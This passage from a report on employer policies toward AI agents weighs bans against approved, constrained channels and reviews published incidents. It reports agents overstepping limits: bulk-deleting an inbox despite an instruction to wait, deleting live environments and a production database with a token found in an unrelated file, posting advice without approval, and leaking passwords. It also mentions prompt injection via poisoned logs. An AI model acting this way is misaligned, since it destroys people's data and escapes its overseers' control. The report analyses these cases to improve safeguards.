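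Such interviews are a good way to find out what managers have tried and what they think went wrong, but not how many employees get around a ban, since managers may not know. Van der Meulen argues that restricting the tools would leave their risks "harder to detect and manage". This is plausible for the people who continue in secret, but it doesn't establish how many would. In the Danish survey, chatbot use under a ban was about a third of the usual rate, so "won't work" is too strong if an employer's aim is to reduce use.

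The center's funding is another reason for some caution, because the member organizations that pay for its research include consultancies and software companies that sell AI services. The advice may still be sound, and the members also include banks and pension funds with good reasons to worry about leaks.

The researchers are more persuasive when they recommend that employers give specific rules, train people and approve some tools. One organization on the Data Board told employees that they could put public information into AI tools but not personal, strategic or proprietary data, and gave them a team to contact when they were unsure. A rule like this is easier to follow than a general warning. It would need more detail for an agent, though, because the analyst doesn't choose each piece of data that OpenClaw reads.

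Zoetis, an animal-health company, set up an internal app store for generative AI. Employees can read a guide to each tool, watch a training video, check the company's policies and apply for a licence. They also submit stories about how they used the tools, which helps the company decide which tools are worth paying for. The data team holds office hours twice a week for questions.

This arrangement addresses two problems that hidden use creates, because the company learns who has a licence and employees can learn from each other without admitting to breaking a rule. But a licence record doesn't show what a tool did, so an employer that offered agents through a similar store would also need logs of their actions. MIT Sloan's account doesn't report whether unapproved use fell at Zoetis.

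### The case for a temporary ban

Massive described its policy to Wired as "mitigate first, investigate second", meaning that a company should stop the use of a new and possibly dangerous tool at once and find out later whether that was the right decision. Samsung gave a similar reason in a 2023 memo, citing "growing concerns about security risks", and it too promised that the ban would end.

The argument is that mistakenly banning a safe agent is easier to reverse than mistakenly allowing a dangerous one. Employees lose some time during a two-month ban but can use the agent afterwards, whereas a dangerous agent allowed for those two months may leak files that nobody can recover. The company is also likely to learn more by waiting. By late April 2026, OpenClaw's developers had released more than 100 updates, many with security fixes, so a company that waited until then could judge a more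 mature product with far more evidence.

The analyst's example shows when this is worthwhile. The agent saves 140 hours a year, and a serious leak does as much harm as losing 20,000 hours. Suppose the analyst obeys the ban, and the risk of a leak is 3% a year while the agent is new but falls to 0.5% after 60 days, once the developers have fixed the worst flaws and IT knows how to configure it.

| Period | Time lost to a ban | Expected loss it prevents |
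|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 23 hours | 99 hours |
| Rest of the year | 117 hours | 84 hours |

The ban is clearly worthwhile for the first 60 days and does more harm than good afterwards. A temporary ban makes sense only if the risk is unusually high at the start and then falls, or if the employer can't yet tell how high it is.

Employees are more likely to obey a short ban than a permanent one, since waiting eight weeks is easier than giving up a useful tool for good. The ban also keeps other work from depending on the agent before IT has examined it. Organizations in the research on shadow IT found it much harder to remove systems that many people already used.

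The main danger of "mitigate first, investigate second" is that nobody gets around to investigating. Whoever lifts a ban will get the blame for the next leak, while few people will blame a manager for time that employees might have saved. Samsung's temporary ban shows how long the delay can be. Chatbot users in Denmark saved about 45 hours a year on average, so an employee without any AI for three years would have lost about 135 hours. Samsung's staff presumably lost less because they had Gauss, the company's own model.

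Valere's approach is a better model because it gave named people a deadline. An employer could go further and have the ban expire automatically unless someone gives written reasons to extend it. The employer should also decide at the start what the investigators must find out, such as whether the agent can work with access to only one folder and whether IT can see everything the agent does.

A temporary ban works much less well on agents that employees already rely on. An analyst who has used OpenClaw every Monday for six months may hide it during a 60-day ban and have little reason to admit to it afterward. In these cases, an employer would do better to ask employees to register their agents without punishment, cut the agents' access to the most sensitive systems, and otherwise let them keep running while it investigates.

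### Published results of the policies

The table compares the cases on the outcomes an employer would want to know. A blank cell means the accounts of the case give no result for that outcome.

| Employer and policy | Adoption | Incidents | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023: chatbot ban, with in-house tools promised | | Three misuse cases before the ban | |
| Samsung, 2026: approved chatbots and agents | Access for all staff in Korea and all Device Experience staff; 2,500 people in the earlier pilot | Mistakes by Claude Code in chip design | |
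| Meta, 2026: OpenClaw barred from company devices, in-house agents promoted | | One exposure of sensitive data, involving an in-house agent | An internal incident report |
| Massive, 2026: warning, then isolated tests | | | |
| Valere, 2026: ban, then a 60-day investigation | | | |
| Kakao, 2026: OpenClaw restricted on its network and work devices | | | |
| Naver, 2026: OpenClaw banned, use of Claude expanded | | | |
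| Danggeun, 2026: OpenClaw and Moltbook blocked | | | |
| Chinese state bodies, 2026: OpenClaw restricted on office computers | | | Some staff told to report existing installations |
| LG CNS, 2026: Claude introduced in phases | Planned access for thousands of employees | | |
| Zoetis: app store for approved AI tools | | | Licence applications and staff reports of use |

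## Incident reports from unsanctioned and sanctioned agents

Companies rarely publish what goes wrong when their employees use agents. The known cases became public through a legal filing, posts by the people affected, leaks to journalists and searches by outsiders. These cases can't show how often agents cause harm, but the better-documented ones show how the harm happened and what access made it possible.

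### Customer records in an unapproved application

On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, learned that someone had handled customer information with an AI application the bank had not authorized. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which the bank's parent company filed with the SEC on 11 May, lists names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth among the disclosed data. On 7 May the parent company judged the incident material, meaning important enough that investors should know, because of the amount and sensitivity of the data. The bank's services kept running, and the company expected no material effect on its finances.

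WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, describes this as the first such filing to result from unauthorized AI use rather than an outside attack, and presumes that an employee was trying to work more efficiently. CB Financial didn't disclose the application, the person or the number of customers, and nothing in the notice suggests that the application was an agent. An employee pasting records into a chatbot, as Samsung's engineers did with source code in 2023, would fit the description equally well.

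The notice also omits how the bank found out and how long the use had gone on. The company promised to strengthen "existing controls" but didn't describe them. The case is therefore good evidence that unapproved AI can expose very sensitive data, but we can learn little from it about which policy failed.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and connected it to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and told it not to act until she agreed.

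The real inbox was much larger. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces older text with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Yue believes that compaction removed her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She noticed but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

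Yue isn't certain of the cause. Before the accident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, and she may have missed one. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but a speaker quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) said it deleted the entire inbox.

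If Yue is right about compaction, the small inbox did not contain enough email to trigger the problem. An IT department could make the same mistake by testing an approved agent on a dozen emails. Yue's task required only suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her email but not to change it. After the accident, the agent stored her rule about approval in its memory, but that is still a written instruction. Removing the agent's permission to delete email would have been more reliable.

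### OpenClaw's security flaws and malicious add-ons

An agent can also do harm when someone attacks the software around the model. *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, mentions two kinds of flaw in OpenClaw. An authentication bypass lets an outsider use a system without logging in properly. Log poisoning lets an attacker insert text into a program's logs, which allows prompt injection if an agent later reads them.

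The entry also describes malicious skills, which are add-ons for OpenClaw, and lists stolen credentials and malware infections as harms that have already occurred. But the summary is AI-generated, gives no number of victims and doesn't separate work computers from home ones. It establishes that the danger is real, but not how common it is.

These flaws are one reason hidden use could be riskier than approved use. An IT department can install security updates and restrict add-ons on agents it knows about. If an analyst installed OpenClaw in February and never updated it, that copy would still have the flaws its developers have since fixed.

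Some suppliers run the agent on a separate computer instead. In *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, The Information describes a version from the startup Genspark that gives each user a virtual machine in the cloud. If the agent downloads malware, the user can reset or destroy the machine. Genspark's version cost $80 or $140 a month at launch, or about $7 to $12 for each hour the analyst's agent saves. The isolation protects the laptop but not a mailbox that the agent has permission to change, so an agent on a virtual machine could have deleted Yue's emails just as quickly.

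### Approved agents that deleted data

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to Cost Explorer, a live system that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

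Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured access role and calls it user error, not an AI failure. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), the company also called AI's involvement a "coincidence". It said Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

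The two explanations are compatible, since a configuration error could have given the agent permission to delete the environment, and the agent could then have used it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program could do the same damage with those permissions. It responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which was sensible under either explanation. Agents were not Amazon's largest source of disruption, since a 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, was far more severe.

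PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. The founder's account is unusually detailed. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the events in this order:

1. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when its credentials didn't match.
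2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, unaware that it also allowed deletions.
4. It sent one command, which deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Railway stored those backups in the same volume.

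Crane noticed almost immediately and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped rebuild the missing reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the lost data by 27 April.

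Crane blames both suppliers and had consulted lawyers, so the account isn't neutral. But Railway confirms one of Crane's main points. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that the website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. The agent had instead used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

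The agent also had written safety rules. Afterwards it listed the ones it had broken, in what Crane calls a confession. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it later in answer to a question. The rule it quoted covered destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, not deletions at a cloud provider. Whoever writes such rules has to foresee each kind of damage, but a token that can't delete anything prevents even deletions that nobody foresaw.

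A less certain case comes from Sweden. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet, based on unnamed sources, that an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The backup had failed, so the editors had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. TV4, the channel that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. As with Amazon, that may fairly describe who granted the access, but an agent could still have deleted the files.

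### Approved agents that gave bad advice or exposed secrets

In March 2026, a Meta engineer used the company's in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The Information, which saw an internal incident report, says the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Landymore reports in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that another employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could access sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view.

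Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data and the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have prevented the exposure with further checks. That defence is partly persuasive, but the agent also posted to a forum without permission, and the second employee might never have seen the advice if it hadn't.

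A similar mistake contributed to one of several disruptions to Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said in a March 2026 statement that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Restricting an AI tool's own access wouldn't prevent this kind of failure, because an employee with legitimate access makes the harmful change.

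Agents that write code can also expose secrets during routine work. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a code review and instead collected all the variables on the computer, leaking live passwords. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. As in the PocketOS case, the agent had access to secrets it didn't need.

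Other leaks come to light only when an outsider looks for them. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots, about 38 per company, that coding agents had put in public code repositories. The screenshots showed customer records and unreleased features. They don't show whether the companies had approved the agents, so the finding isn't evidence for or against either policy.

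### Whether another policy would have stopped the harm

The judgements in this table are inferences from the published accounts. "Ban" means a ban on AI tools the employer hasn't approved. The constrained channel is the one described earlier, with narrow credentials, an isolated workspace and required approval for irreversible actions.

| Case | Paper ban | Enforced ban | Constrained channel |
|---|---|---|---|
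| Community Bank | Unclear, since the use was already unauthorized | Probably, on the bank's own machines | Possibly, if the employee had chosen to use it |
| Yue's inbox | No, if it covered only work devices | No, if she used a personal computer and account | Yes, with permission to read but not delete |
| Attacks on OpenClaw | Only for employees who obeyed | Mostly, on company machines | Partly, through updates and vetted add-ons |
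| Amazon's Cost Explorer | No | No | Probably, with a second person's approval |
| PocketOS | No | No | Yes, if the agent couldn't reach the token |
| Swedish television season | No | No | Probably, if the agent had worked on a copy |
| Meta's forum | No | No | Partly, if the engineer had checked the post before approving it |

In the last four cases, a ban on unapproved agents would have made no difference because the companies apparently let the agents do this work. A ban on all agents would have prevented these accidents, but the companies would also have lost whatever useful work their agents did.

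The table is probably too favourable to constrained channels, because it is easy to design a safeguard after reading how an accident happened. Amazon normally required a second approval and PocketOS had written rules, yet neither safeguard stopped the deletion. An actual channel might have similar gaps. For example, an IT department that put the PocketOS agent in a sandbox could have copied the whole project folder into it, including the token.

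Approval requests also help only if the person reading them understands the consequences. If the PocketOS agent had asked to delete a "staging volume", Crane might have agreed, believing only test data was at risk. A 48-hour delay would have worked even if Crane had approved the request.

### Why the reports yield no incident rate

Comparing the number of reported failures among unsanctioned and sanctioned agents can't show which group is more likely to cause harm. That would require knowing how many people used each kind of agent, how much they used them, and how many incidents never became public. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, but even a neutral collection would have this limitation.

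The number of published cases depends on three quantities:

Published cases = users × incidents per user × share of incidents that become public

Suppose journalists know of 60 incidents with approved agents and 30 with unsanctioned ones, and each group has the same number of users. If both kinds of incident are equally likely to become public, approved agents cause twice as many incidents per user. But if an incident with an approved agent is six times as likely to become public, the same published cases would mean that unsanctioned agents cause three times as many.

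Approved agents probably get more publicity per incident. Companies keep logs of what these agents do and write internal reviews, and journalists obtained accounts of such reviews at Meta and Amazon. If the analyst's hidden OpenClaw deletes a shared folder, the analyst can say they deleted it by mistake. Bello and Hastings note that employees use personal AI accounts largely outside their employers' logging, which leaves researchers with little data. Companies may also choose not to disclose the incidents they detect.

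Legal duties also affect which cases appear. Community Bank's parent had to tell investors because its shares trade publicly. A privately owned bank with the same leak might have had to notify its customers and regulators, but it wouldn't have filed a notice with the SEC.

Public databases inherit these gaps. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers the incident with Yue's inbox and cites a single news article. The database's editors created the entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event, although her post eventually drew close to 10 million views. An ordinary employee's lost emails are unlikely to get an entry.

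Totals also depend on what the editors count. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* includes the Cost Explorer interruption alongside Amazon's denial that AI caused it. The OECD's monitor classes the Korean companies' restrictions on OpenClaw as a hazard, not an incident, on the grounds that no harm had been reported. Yet the AI-generated summary on the same page, OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks*, mentions "incidents of data exposure", so counting from the summary would give a different total than counting by the label.

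Published cases also leave out the accidents that safeguards prevented. If a credential with limited permissions stops an agent from deleting a database, the agent gets an error message and no journalist writes about it. A collection of failures will therefore include almost no examples of safeguards working.

### What the serious cases have in common

The Meta incident suggested that approval alone doesn't make an agent safe, and the deletions at Amazon and PocketOS confirm it. The same companies might have had more accidents if every employee had brought their own agent, so the deletions don't show that approval is useless.

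In the deletions, the kind of access an agent had mattered more than whether it was approved. Yue's personal agent, Amazon's Kiro and the PocketOS agent could all delete live data directly. Yue and PocketOS had relied partly on written instructions to prevent unwanted deletions, and the instructions failed for both an unsanctioned agent and an approved one. An employer could reasonably start by removing permission to delete from every agent that doesn't need it.

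Quick detection didn't prevent the damage. Yue was watching her inbox, and Crane knew about the deletion within minutes, but the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds. The lasting harm at PocketOS was limited because Railway could recover the data. The Swedish editors had no working backup of their finished season and had to redo months of work.

Leaks are harder to repair than deletions. A provider can restore a deleted database, but nobody can take back a leaked Social Security number, and customers can't easily change theirs. An employer can therefore tolerate some risk of deletion if it keeps separate backups and delays permanent deletions, but it has to keep confidential records away from any agent that doesn't need them, including approved ones.
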